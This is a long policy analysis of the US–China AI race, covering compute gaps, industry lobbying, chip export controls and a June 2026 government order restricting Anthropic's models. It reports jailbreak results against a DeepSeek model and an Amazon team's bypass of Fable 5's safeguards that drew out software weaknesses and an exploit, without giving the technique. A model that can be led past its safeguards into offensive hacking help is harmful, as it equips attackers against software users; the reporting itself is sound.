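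The first steps of the argument are well supported, although the compute figures vary. Anthropic cites a study in which America would have roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector after tighter restrictions, whereas 80,000 Hours estimates that it already has about 16 times as much. The claim that closing the loopholes would produce a lead of 12 to 24 months is weaker, because it depends on how much of China's progress comes from smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation, which outsiders can only estimate. ChinaTalk puts the lead at 13 to 14 months if China could not follow American work, which is near the bottom of Anthropic's range.

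Anthropic also makes a safety argument for a large lead. When the two countries are close, it expects companies to release models sooner and with fewer precautions, and governments to avoid rules that might slow their own side. It adds that Chinese developers do less safety work. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When testers used a common jailbreak (wording that gets round a model's safeguards), a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. These figures are a reason to worry about Chinese models, but the safety argument also depends on American companies using a longer lead to be more careful, which the figures do not show.

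All three of Anthropic's policy requests would help its business. It also accepted some cost in September 2025, when it stopped selling to companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by firms based in China and other restricted regions. Chhabra told the Senate that no other frontier developer had gone so far. It is hard to say how large the cost was without knowing how much those customers had been paying.

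### How China became an argument against regulation

Zuckerberg used the argument in 2018, the year after China published its national AI plan. Senators had called him to testify about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned them that if America restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, it would fall behind Chinese competitors. Transformer points out that two years earlier he had gone jogging in Tiananmen Square while trying to win over the Chinese government.

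The loudest early voices on the AI race with China came mostly from the technology industry and the defence establishment, according to *US China AI Race*, published by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, told Congress that the United States was unprepared for Chinese competition. The commission wanted more federal research money, five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and commercial suppliers, and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment.

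These proposals called for a more active government. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes how the industry first used the race to argue for deregulation and then for industrial policy, in which the state removes obstacles to building data centres, buys AI for itself and denies chips to rivals. A company can argue for both, since it may want a subsidy and an exemption from regulation at the same time.

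Arguments against regulation resurged after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, wrote in an essay opposing safety rules that the greatest risk of AI was China winning "global dominance". *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, finds that industry witnesses often invoked hostility between countries. They linked American values with unfettered development, and several senators then repeated the link. One witness, Rijul Gupta of the company DeepMedia AI, cautioned against strict rules on the grounds that China had adopted them, whereas Zuckerberg had warned that China's looser rules would let it win.

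In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and power to beat China. Shortly afterwards he launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres, and is worth over $1.5 billion according to Transformer. Aschenbrenner gains if policymakers act on his essay, but unlike most people who write about the race, he also loses money if his forecast is wrong.

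On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, Wang took out a full-page ad in the Washington Post telling him that America "must win the AI war". A code in the ad linked to a letter with a five-point plan. His company, Scale AI, already had a $249 million defence deal from 2022. By September, Senator Cruz was making the case against regulation himself at the Axios event.

### Who profits, and whether it matters

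Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance, and his co-authors Yi-Ling Liu, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell center their critique on the contracts and investments above. They argue that technology companies have used the China story to win export controls, military work and lighter regulation, and that the story may be wrong about what China is trying to do. Liu's article in Transformer, which Hashim edits, draws on their joint paper. Liu acknowledges that some people who tell the story are sincere.

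Ó hÉigeartaigh had gone further on his own. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he calls the idea of a US–China race for global dominance largely a fiction, because a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. He writes that the actual race to build human-level AI is mainly between American companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites his conclusion that "US-associated actors" constructed and promoted almost all of the story of a race to superintelligence. The paper also warns that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the story becomes widely accepted.

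The critics also have backers. Liu discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes that also funds the centre where she works. The foundation once gave OpenAI $30 million. It also paid for research at RAND and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two policy institutes that Transformer names among the influences on Biden's chip policy, so Liu is criticising a policy that her funder's grantees helped to shape. A foundation worried about catastrophe might still welcome an argument that removes an obstacle to slower AI development.

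Before Chhabra joined Anthropic, he advised the Biden White House on technology, and Transformer, citing WIRED, lists him among the people who did the key work on the 2022 export controls. When he told the Senate that the controls had worked, he was defending his own record as well as his employer's interests.

Chhabra may still have been right. At a Beijing conference in January 2026, Chinese executives named limited computing capacity and American export controls among their main obstacles, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company surpassing OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20%. Alibaba competes with Anthropic, yet the Chinese executives described the effect of the controls much as Chhabra did. They have reasons to complain about chips, since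 complaints may bring government money or lower investors' expectations, but agreement between competitors is better evidence than either side's word alone.

Motives also cannot settle the dispute between Nvidia and Anthropic, because the two companies want opposite things and both would profit from being believed. The record of contracts and lobbying shows why Americans hear so much about a race, but finding out whether the Chinese government is in one requires evidence about China. Critics who use that record to judge whether China is racing make the same kind of leap as the companies they criticise.

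### Six claims about Chinese strengths

Many people who accept that Chinese models are months behind still think that China is winning in some other way. Qian collects six such claims and calls them the "but China" bundle. Three are about inputs to AI (talent, electricity and data), and three are about outputs (commercial success, the use of open-weight models, and the spread of AI through the economy). People cite the inputs to predict that China will soon speed up, and the outputs to argue that the frontier is America's only advantage, so America must not give up any of its lead there.

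Qian thinks people mistake resources for useful capabilities, single examples for the whole picture, and government plans for results. She also asks whether each input could change frontier progress during a deliberate slowdown, since an advantage that takes 15 years to appear is no reason to refuse a six-month pause.

**Talent.** Several well-known researchers have gone back to China, including Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot, and Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist. Chhabra told the Senate that China also produces far more science and engineering graduates than the United States. Qian replies with a study in which 87 of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth of American salaries and have fewer chips for experiments. The study offers little evidence about graduates who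 never leave China, the group Chhabra had in mind, but they also need chips.

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian counters that industry uses almost two-thirds of it and that China has less per person. Neither point seems decisive, because a data centre needs spare power where it is built, and a national average per person doesn't measure that. Chhabra's figures on spare capacity are more relevant. China has 80 to 100% more generating capacity than it needs, compared with about 15% for a typical American regional grid, and in 2024 it added over 400 gigawatts, more than ten times what the United States added. Much of the new capacity was solar and wind, which on average produce well below their rated output, but China clearly has power to spare. Qian's better argument is that power cannot replace chips. Cheap electricity lets a developer run less efficient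 chips, but the developer still needs enough of them.

State surveillance gives Chinese developers less of an advantage in training data than people often assume. For pretraining, developers in both countries draw on much the same internet, and Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content. Popular Chinese platforms such as WeChat block outside crawlers, and Qian says Chinese companies have little incentive to share data with each other. Camera footage and payment records are poor material for post-training, which needs specialised examples and practice tasks. American developers have moved much of their compute to post-training, while the Chinese industry that supplies data for it is still young.

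### How widely people use Chinese models

The claim about open-weight use is the best supported by data. OpenRouter measures traffic in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Chinese models handled an average of 11% of its traffic in 2025 and have exceeded 30% every week since early February 2026, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that they processed 61.2 trillion of 127 trillion tokens, or 48%, in the week of 7 to 13 September, compared with 21.8 trillion for American models. In the week ending 22 November, they processed about 111 trillion of 210 trillion, or 53%, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

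Counting tokens favours cheap models, and an OpenRouter employee told CNBC that Chinese open models cost 60 to 90% less than American ones. If American models charged $10 per million tokens, their customers would have paid $218 million for that week's traffic in September. Users of Chinese models would have paid about $245 million at a 60% discount, but about $61 million at a 90% discount. Which country's models led that week in spending therefore depends on the discount, which varies from model to model.

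Not even all of that money reaches China, because anyone can run an open-weight model and charge for it. The Japanese technology editor 一色 (2026), in *あなたが使うAIの「中身」、実は中国モデルかも 米企業のAPI利用で58％*, describes how the American company Cursor launched a coding model in March 2026 and called it frontier-level. Within a day a developer found the name of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's traffic, and the company admitted that it had built on the Chinese model, which customers had been using without knowing it. Because of such hidden use, OpenRouter's figures could understate how much the whole market uses Chinese models, even though the service's customers are unusually ready to switch models.

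A second measure also favours China. Roughly 70% of the models adapted from existing ones on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, start from a Chinese base, according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. A large Chinese share is to be expected, because most leading American models are closed and outsiders can't adapt them this way.

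The evidence for the claim of commercial success is much weaker. 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. A company that gives its product away and competes on price can have many users and little income. Low income is a disadvantage in the race because it limits what Chinese labs can spend on their next models, but giving their technology away may be a good strategy if the aim is for the world to run on it.

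The evidence on the spread of AI through China's economy is thinner and mostly goes against the popular claim. In October 2025, the Communist Party's Central Committee called for wider use of AI in industry, culture and public health. Four months later, The Wire China (2026) reported that adoption was still significantly lower in China than in the United States and other major markets. Carnegie Endowment (2025) doubts that Beijing can repeat its earlier success in spreading new technology. Chinese companies attracted 48% of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups in 2017, up from 11% in 2016, but venture capital for them has since dropped. Quoting the government's adoption targets as evidence of a Chinese lead is the mistake Qian describes.

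Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, suggests another way to interpret these results in Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?* He counts a country as leading wherever a skilled user can do something with its models that they can't do with the other country's. By that definition, the US leads on the hardest tasks, while China leads for people who need a strong model they can run on their own machines without the developer's permission, such as a hospital that cannot send patient records to an outside company. Releasing the next closed American model three months sooner would not help that hospital, but it might switch to a better American open-weight model.

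## Chip exports: withholding computing power or selling it

American officials who want to stay ahead of China disagree about exporting chips. Some want to withhold them so that Chinese developers cannot train models as good as American ones, while others want to sell them so that the world, including China, keeps depending on American technology. Washington has acted on both ideas since 2022. When BIS (2026) announced a rule against renting large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies, it also said it was committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology".

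### What each policy assumes

The case for withholding chips assumes that compute is what limits Chinese developers, that the United States can keep chips away from them, and that China cannot soon make enough good chips of its own. The case would be much weaker if a Chinese model matched the best American ones with a small fraction of the compute and without copying them, or if China made enough chips to replace the withheld American ones.

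This case is hard to refute while Chinese developers can still get around the controls. Supporters can point to smuggled or rented chips when a Chinese model does well, and credit the controls when one falls behind. A fair test needs a period in which Washington has blocked most of these workarounds, and 2027 may be the first.

The case for selling chips rests mainly on the difficulty of switching away from Nvidia. Most AI developers write software for Nvidia's chips using CUDA, Nvidia's own programming system, and would have to rework much of it to use another company's chips. If Chinese developers can buy from Nvidia, supporters argue, they will stay with CUDA, Huawei will have fewer customers, and Washington will keep some influence over China's AI industry. The argument assumes that the chips on sale will not help Chinese developers enough to end America's lead, and that Beijing will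 let its companies buy them at the expense of its own chipmakers. If Beijing favoured domestic chips just as strongly when American ones were on offer, the argument would fail for China, though it might still hold for other countries.

Washington can turn China's dependence on American chips into influence only by threatening to cut off supply, and a buyer who expects that threat has good reason to look for another supplier.

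The two policies conflict much less outside China. The United States can sell chips to Malaysia or Brazil and still refuse them to Chinese companies, as long as it can find out who uses the chips after they arrive.

### From the first controls to the diffusion rule

The Biden administration's rule of 7 October 2022 set the pattern for later controls. BIS scores a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), roughly how many trillion operations it can do per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is about 15,800. The 2022 rule required a licence for chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. In a later notice, BIS said the aim was to keep China from buying or making chips "critical for military advantage".

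Nvidia kept selling to China by slowing the connections between chips. In October 2023 BIS stopped relying on connection speed, which brought the slowed chips under export controls. BIS also tried to stop Chinese companies from ordering chips through affiliates abroad, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. The chip's performance score was only about 2,400, but its fast memory made it better at running finished models than at training new ones.

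Chinese companies also began renting computing power abroad. The 2023 rule covered chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not expressly mention foreign data centres that kept the chips and sold computing time to Chinese customers. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips, ranking far higher than the size of their economies would suggest. Some of those chips probably went on to China illegally, but Chinese developers had little need to smuggle chips if they could rent them, apparently legally.

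In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which extended licensing worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. It would have let a customer import about 1,700 H100s a year (26.9 million TPP) without a licence. Although the rule was restrictive, the White House defended it partly with the argument for selling, saying it wanted the world's AI to run on "American rails".

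Chip companies and allied governments protested. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS argued that the rule would burden American companies and offend the countries placed in its second tier. The replacement took 18 months, during which the old rule formally remained in place and companies guessed which parts still applied.

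### The H20, the H200 and the export programme

The Trump administration first tightened controls, telling Nvidia in April 2025 that it needed a licence to export its H20 chip to China. It said Chinese buyers might use the chip in a supercomputer. In July it reversed the decision. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said on CNBC that America should keep its best chips but sell China enough for its developers to become "addicted" to American technology. He also linked the reversal to a trade deal over Chinese magnets, so the AI race was not the only consideration. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from these sales.

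The same month as the reversal, Trump signed an executive order creating the American AI Exports Program. It directs the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to offer foreign buyers packages covering the whole AI stack. The government can support the packages it chooses with loans and diplomacy. The order's stated aim is to spread American technology and make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. The packages must still comply with export controls, so the programme promotes sales to third countries without opening the Chinese market.

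On 8 December 2025 Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. The H200 scores six to seven times as high as the H20. Trump said the sales would benefit American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers. In January 2026 BIS said it would consider licences case by case, instead of normally refusing them, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory speeds below 6,500 gigabytes a second. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and a product's shipments to China could not exceed half of its sales to American customers. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits.

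Very few H200s reached China under these terms. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of BIS, called the shipments "minimal". This was at least partly because Beijing had effectively blocked imports to make Chinese companies use domestic chips. Hindustan Times reports that many H200s are said to be stockpiled in Hong Kong, and that Beijing could let some through if the shortage gets worse.

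Beijing's refusal is the clearest evidence so far that selling to China will not keep it dependent. Supporters of sales can reply that the offer came too late, because Beijing had already learned from three years of controls and a sudden ban on the H20 not to rely on American suppliers. Even if they are right, the policy is unlikely to work now, because Washington cannot easily regain Beijing's trust.

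### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

BIS announced its new rule on 15 November 2026, and it took effect four days later. Its official purpose is to stop Chinese companies from getting around the existing controls by using chips in third countries. The rule also formally abolishes most of the diffusion rule.

Its main provision applies worldwide. A company needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre gives certain customers access to more than 12 million TPP. These customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. BIS combines the computing power of data centres that share work over a network, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting one large system across several buildings.

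The table uses The National Law Review's figures to show how many chips it takes to exceed the limit. The third column shows how BIS treats direct sales of each chip to China.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Direct sale to China | Chips needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | Case by case since January 2026 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | Case by case since January 2026 | 574 |
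| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | Normally refused | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | 54,000 | Normally refused | 223 |

DeepSeek reported that the main training of V3, its December 2024 model, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. DeepSeek used 2,048 of them and finished in under two months. With 758, the same work would take about five months. The limit therefore allows experiments and the training of models like those of two years ago, but training a new flagship model under it would be very slow.

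The seller has to find out who rents the computing power. BIS expects it to obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether anyone in China owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses, BIS presumes that the seller knows about the forbidden use unless the seller can resolve the doubt. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that even after delivery, a data centre that bought its chips for other customers needs permission before it gives Chinese companies more than the permitted amount of computing power.

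A separate provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Recipients with an American parent company are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. This exemption lets American cloud companies keep expanding in Southeast Asia while their local competitors wait for licences, so the provision serves the aims of both spreading American technology and keeping chips from China. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the rule requires licences for the United Arab Emirates, except in deals between approved companies.

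The rule still leaves Chinese companies some ways to get compute. It does not cover chips inside the United States, because nobody has exported them, so a Chinese company may still be able to rent time in an American data centre. Data centres can apply for an exemption for commercial recommendation systems, such as software that chooses which video a user sees next. BIS will also judge licence applications case by case and could approve many of them. Operators that were already serving Chinese customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA's report on guidance BIS issued on 1 December.

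BIS also claims that its 2023 rule already banned some of this renting, at least where a Chinese company was a data centre's main user. BIS had earlier advised the opposite, and companies relied on that advice. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past deals "contestable". BIS could use these claims to penalise companies for contracts they signed when they thought renting was legal.

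### Smuggling and the Nvidia investigation

The rule followed weeks of scrutiny of Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centres in Malaysia. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) reports that Megaspeed bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years. American investigators suspect that some of the chips went to China illegally, which Megaspeed denies.

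The Commerce and Justice departments had been investigating since 2024. Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* describes a joint statement in which the departments said that Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month. The government therefore suspected a problem at least two years before it restricted rentals. The Chinese models released in 2026 may have increased the pressure, but the publicity around Nvidia probably had more effect on the timing of the rule.

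House Democrats want to know whether Nvidia influenced the US investigation of Megaspeed. Hindustan Times' *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* reports that Nvidia asked Commerce investigators for a meeting in August 2025 and told them Kessler had said it could. BIS says it enforces the law "strictly by the book", and Nvidia describes such contacts as routine consultation. No congressional inquiry has established that Nvidia interfered.

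Nvidia's Jensen Huang testified to Congress in early December. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, reported that after 11 hours he admitted some of the company's chips had ended up in China, but said Nvidia had not known. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying about smuggling and alleged that Nvidia had sold nearly a million advanced chips to China. She did not say in her opening statement how many of those sales were illegal. Her figure does not necessarily contradict Kessler's "minimal", which referred only to the H200.

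The hearings show how easily a smuggling case becomes an argument about the race. Senator Tim Scott, the Republican who chaired the session on 3 December, said that "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence" and wanted the door to China "slammed shut" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Warren, a Democrat who also wants to rein in AI development at home, agreed with him about chips and said she was working to pass export restrictions that Congress had dropped from the previous year's defence bill. Support for withholding chips therefore includes both supporters and opponents of faster American AI development.

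On 30 November Nvidia announced that it had deployed technology to track where its chips are. The Financial Times reported that the company had also told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries on the new list. Tracking can show that a chip has moved to China, but not who is using a chip in Malaysia over the internet, so it helps against smuggling much more than against rental.

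### What the controls are doing to Chinese developers

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimates that rented chips abroad make up nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another fifth. Even if the new rule stopped all renting, Chinese developers would keep the chips already in China, which provide about three-quarters of their compute. If the United States has about 16 times as much compute as China, counting rented chips as China's, ending the rentals would raise the ratio to about 21. All these figures are uncertain, especially the one for smuggling.

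A national average also hides large differences between companies. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, are believed to have large stocks of Nvidia chips and get first choice of the best Chinese ones. Moonshot rents the computing power it trains on and prefers overseas suppliers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, says that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas access. Its next flagship model, Kimi K4, might then arrive around the middle of 2027. That is the worst case, because Moonshot can still rent below the limit and its suppliers can apply for licences. The company is already looking for more capacity in Europe, and The Information reported that it had scrapped a $150 million deal for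 Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

The delay to Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, which has about 3 trillion parameters, is weaker evidence of the November rule's effect, because the rule came into force only in the month the model was due. One of Reuters' sources blamed the delay so far partly on American companies' improved defences against distillation, but expected the chip rule to delay the model further. Meanwhile, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model a quarter the size of GLM-5.5. Z.ai claims that GLM-5.4 performs as well as models with 2 or 3 trillion parameters. If independent tests confirm that claim, a shortage of chips may hold Z.ai back less than the missed date suggests.

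Some executives have described the problem publicly. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that the restrictions would slow training of its Hunyuan models and delay updates. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company's shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years. These statements deserve more weight than anonymous ones, even though the executives have an incentive to complain about chips.

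Businesses that only use AI have noticed the export controls much less. Jia Zijian, who runs an education technology company, told AFP that few companies building AI applications train their own models, and that even those do not need the most powerful chips. The controls could therefore slow the development of China's best models but do little to stop Chinese companies from using existing ones.

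### Whether the controls help China's chipmakers

Critics object that each new restriction gives Chinese chipmakers customers they could not have won on their own. Zhang Yi, founder of the research firm iiMedia, told AFP that the latest controls could be "an accelerator" for Chinese chips. DeepSeek and Z.ai have been working with Huawei to build systems around its Ascend processors, which means moving their software from CUDA to Huawei's equivalent, CANN. Every program they move makes the switch easier for the next developer. Companies that have already switched may not return to American chips, even if the United States offers to sell them again.

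Chinese chipmakers' growing share of their home market seems to support the critics, but a larger share does not necessarily mean that China is getting more chips. Huawei's share of the Chinese market for AI processors doubled in two years to about a fifth in 2025, according to the broker Everbright Securities. The bank UBS thinks Chinese companies could supply nearly 90% of the market in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. For example, if domestic makers supplied 40 of the 100 chips China bought in 2025 and 54 of the 60 it bought in 2028, their share would rise from 40% to 90% even though total purchases fell.

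Supporters of the controls reply that China is trying to replace American chips anyway, as its treatment of the H200 suggests, and that manufacturing is holding it back. SMIC, the foundry that makes Huawei's processors, has limited capacity and still cannot produce the most advanced chips, largely because it struggles to get the best chipmaking tools. CXMT, a memory maker, has begun producing HBM3, a type of fast memory that South Korean companies were shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of the HBM3 it makes is usable. More orders will not quickly solve either problem. The November rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign foundries.

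This reply is convincing for the next year or two but much less so for the 2030s. Guaranteed customers provide money that can eventually pay for better factories, and engineers learn by fixing bad production lines. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the gap to widen in the near term, but he also thinks the move to domestic chips could later make China's industry less vulnerable to American controls. Whether a wider gap now is worth that risk depends on when the lead matters most. Someone who expects decisive AI systems by 2028 will accept a stronger Huawei in 2035, while someone who expects slow and steady progress should worry more about losing the Chinese market for good.

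### How both sides used DeepSeek's success

After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that export controls had become more important. He wrote that DeepSeek had roughly matched American models that were 7 to 10 months older, at a cost in line with the usual fall in prices, using chips that Washington had not yet banned and some that were probably smuggled. He concluded that Washington should close the gaps in the controls. On an earnings call in May 2025, Nvidia's Jensen Huang cited DeepSeek to argue for selling chips to China. He said China already had good AI, so what mattered was whether it would run on American chips, and America would win if models like DeepSeek's worked best on them.

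R1 did not settle the argument because it was consistent with both accounts. DeepSeek had trained V3, R1's base model, on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. R1's success therefore did not show that a ban in force had failed, or that the controls had already pushed China's best developers onto domestic chips.

The argument returned with Kimi K3 in July 2026. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote that China's advances had left American AI policy "at a crucial crossroads". The White House official who accused Moonshot of using restricted chips through Thailand was in effect attributing K3 to chips that got around the controls, which supports tightening them. Moonshot credited the model's design, and if that is right, chips matter less than supporters of the controls think. Outsiders could judge between these explanations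 if they knew which chips Moonshot had used and for how long, but Moonshot may have broken American rules, so it has little reason to publish that.

Models trained entirely on Chinese chips would be better evidence, because neither smuggled nor rented Nvidia chips could explain their results. Chan calls their performance "the real benchmark going forward". Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, expects it to become clear in 2027 whether Huawei's systems can run reliably through the long training a flagship model needs. If a model trained only on Chinese chips came close to the best American models without relying on distillation, that would be strong evidence against withholding chips. If Chinese developers fell a year or more behind, Huang's claim that China will have good AI with or without American chips would look much weaker.

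## Export controls on access to models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse in hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to keep both models from foreigners, and that evening Anthropic switched them off for every customer. Unlike chip controls, which limit what Chinese developers can build, the order limited who could use a finished American model, and most of the people who lost access had no connection to China.

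### Eighteen days in June

The dispute began with Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, show how to exploit one. Nolan (2026), in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model*, cites reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised this with senior officials on 11 June. Dario Amodei then spoke to officials several times and argued that the bypass was narrow.

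Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. In it, Lutnick required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report. A person familiar with the company told Nolan that it had 90 minutes to comply. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

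The order did not forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Blocking foreign internet connections would not have been enough, because the deemed-export rule also covers foreigners inside the United States, who can connect from American addresses. Checking the users at business customers was even harder. National Law Review (2026) points out that companies build models into their own software, which may automatically pass on a foreign employee's request. Anthropic would have had to know the citizenship of its customers' staff as well as its own.

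On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, which Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) puts at around 100. In his second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he credited Anthropic with "significant progress". According to Mondaq, the exemption also covered foreign employees of Anthropic and the approved organisations. The version with fewer safeguards therefore returned first, to users the government had approved, while the public version remained unavailable.

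Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said it blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests from programmers. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, in return for the reversal, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, finds that he set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

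### What officials said about the risk

Lutnick's first letter mentioned the risk of military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern getting hold of the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not explain what those users might do with them or why every foreigner had to lose access. Semafor, citing unnamed sources, reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used Amazon's technique, but Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations.

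White House adviser David Sacks gave a fuller account on X, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents alongside Anthropic's. According to Sacks, a trusted partner had shown that the bypass could turn Fable 5 into a cyber weapon, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Anthropic had already published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) on the evening of the order. It wrote that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that the technique had revealed minor weaknesses that were already known.

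Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. Several less capable ones found the same weaknesses, and every model it tried could reproduce the one exploit that had been demonstrated. The models tested included Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, so Chinese military hackers could have got these results from a Chinese model. Anthropic ran these tests on its own behalf, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position.

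An administration official gave Axios a better argument for the order: no other model on the market was as capable as Mythos. On this view, the danger was what someone might get out of Fable 5 with a broader bypass. Anthropic's own statements lend this some support. The company says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software weaknesses better than all but the most skilled people, and it expects someone to find a broad bypass of its safeguards eventually.

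The argument fits badly with how the case started and ended. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved it before its release. If the worry was a future, broader bypass, blocking one narrow technique should not have been enough to remove that worry. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee that the order rested on the government's own risk assessment, and he named CAISI as the office that makes such assessments. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. The government has not published an assessment that would resolve the conflict.

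### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick cited two legal powers. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Commerce had never used this power before, an expert told Reuters. The second, in the export regulations, applies when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, and lets BIS tell a company privately, in an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence. These letters take effect at once, without public consultation, and BIS had previously used them to block chip sales to China. Kessler told the committee that the departments of State, Defense and Energy did not have to approve them, S&P Global (2026) reports.

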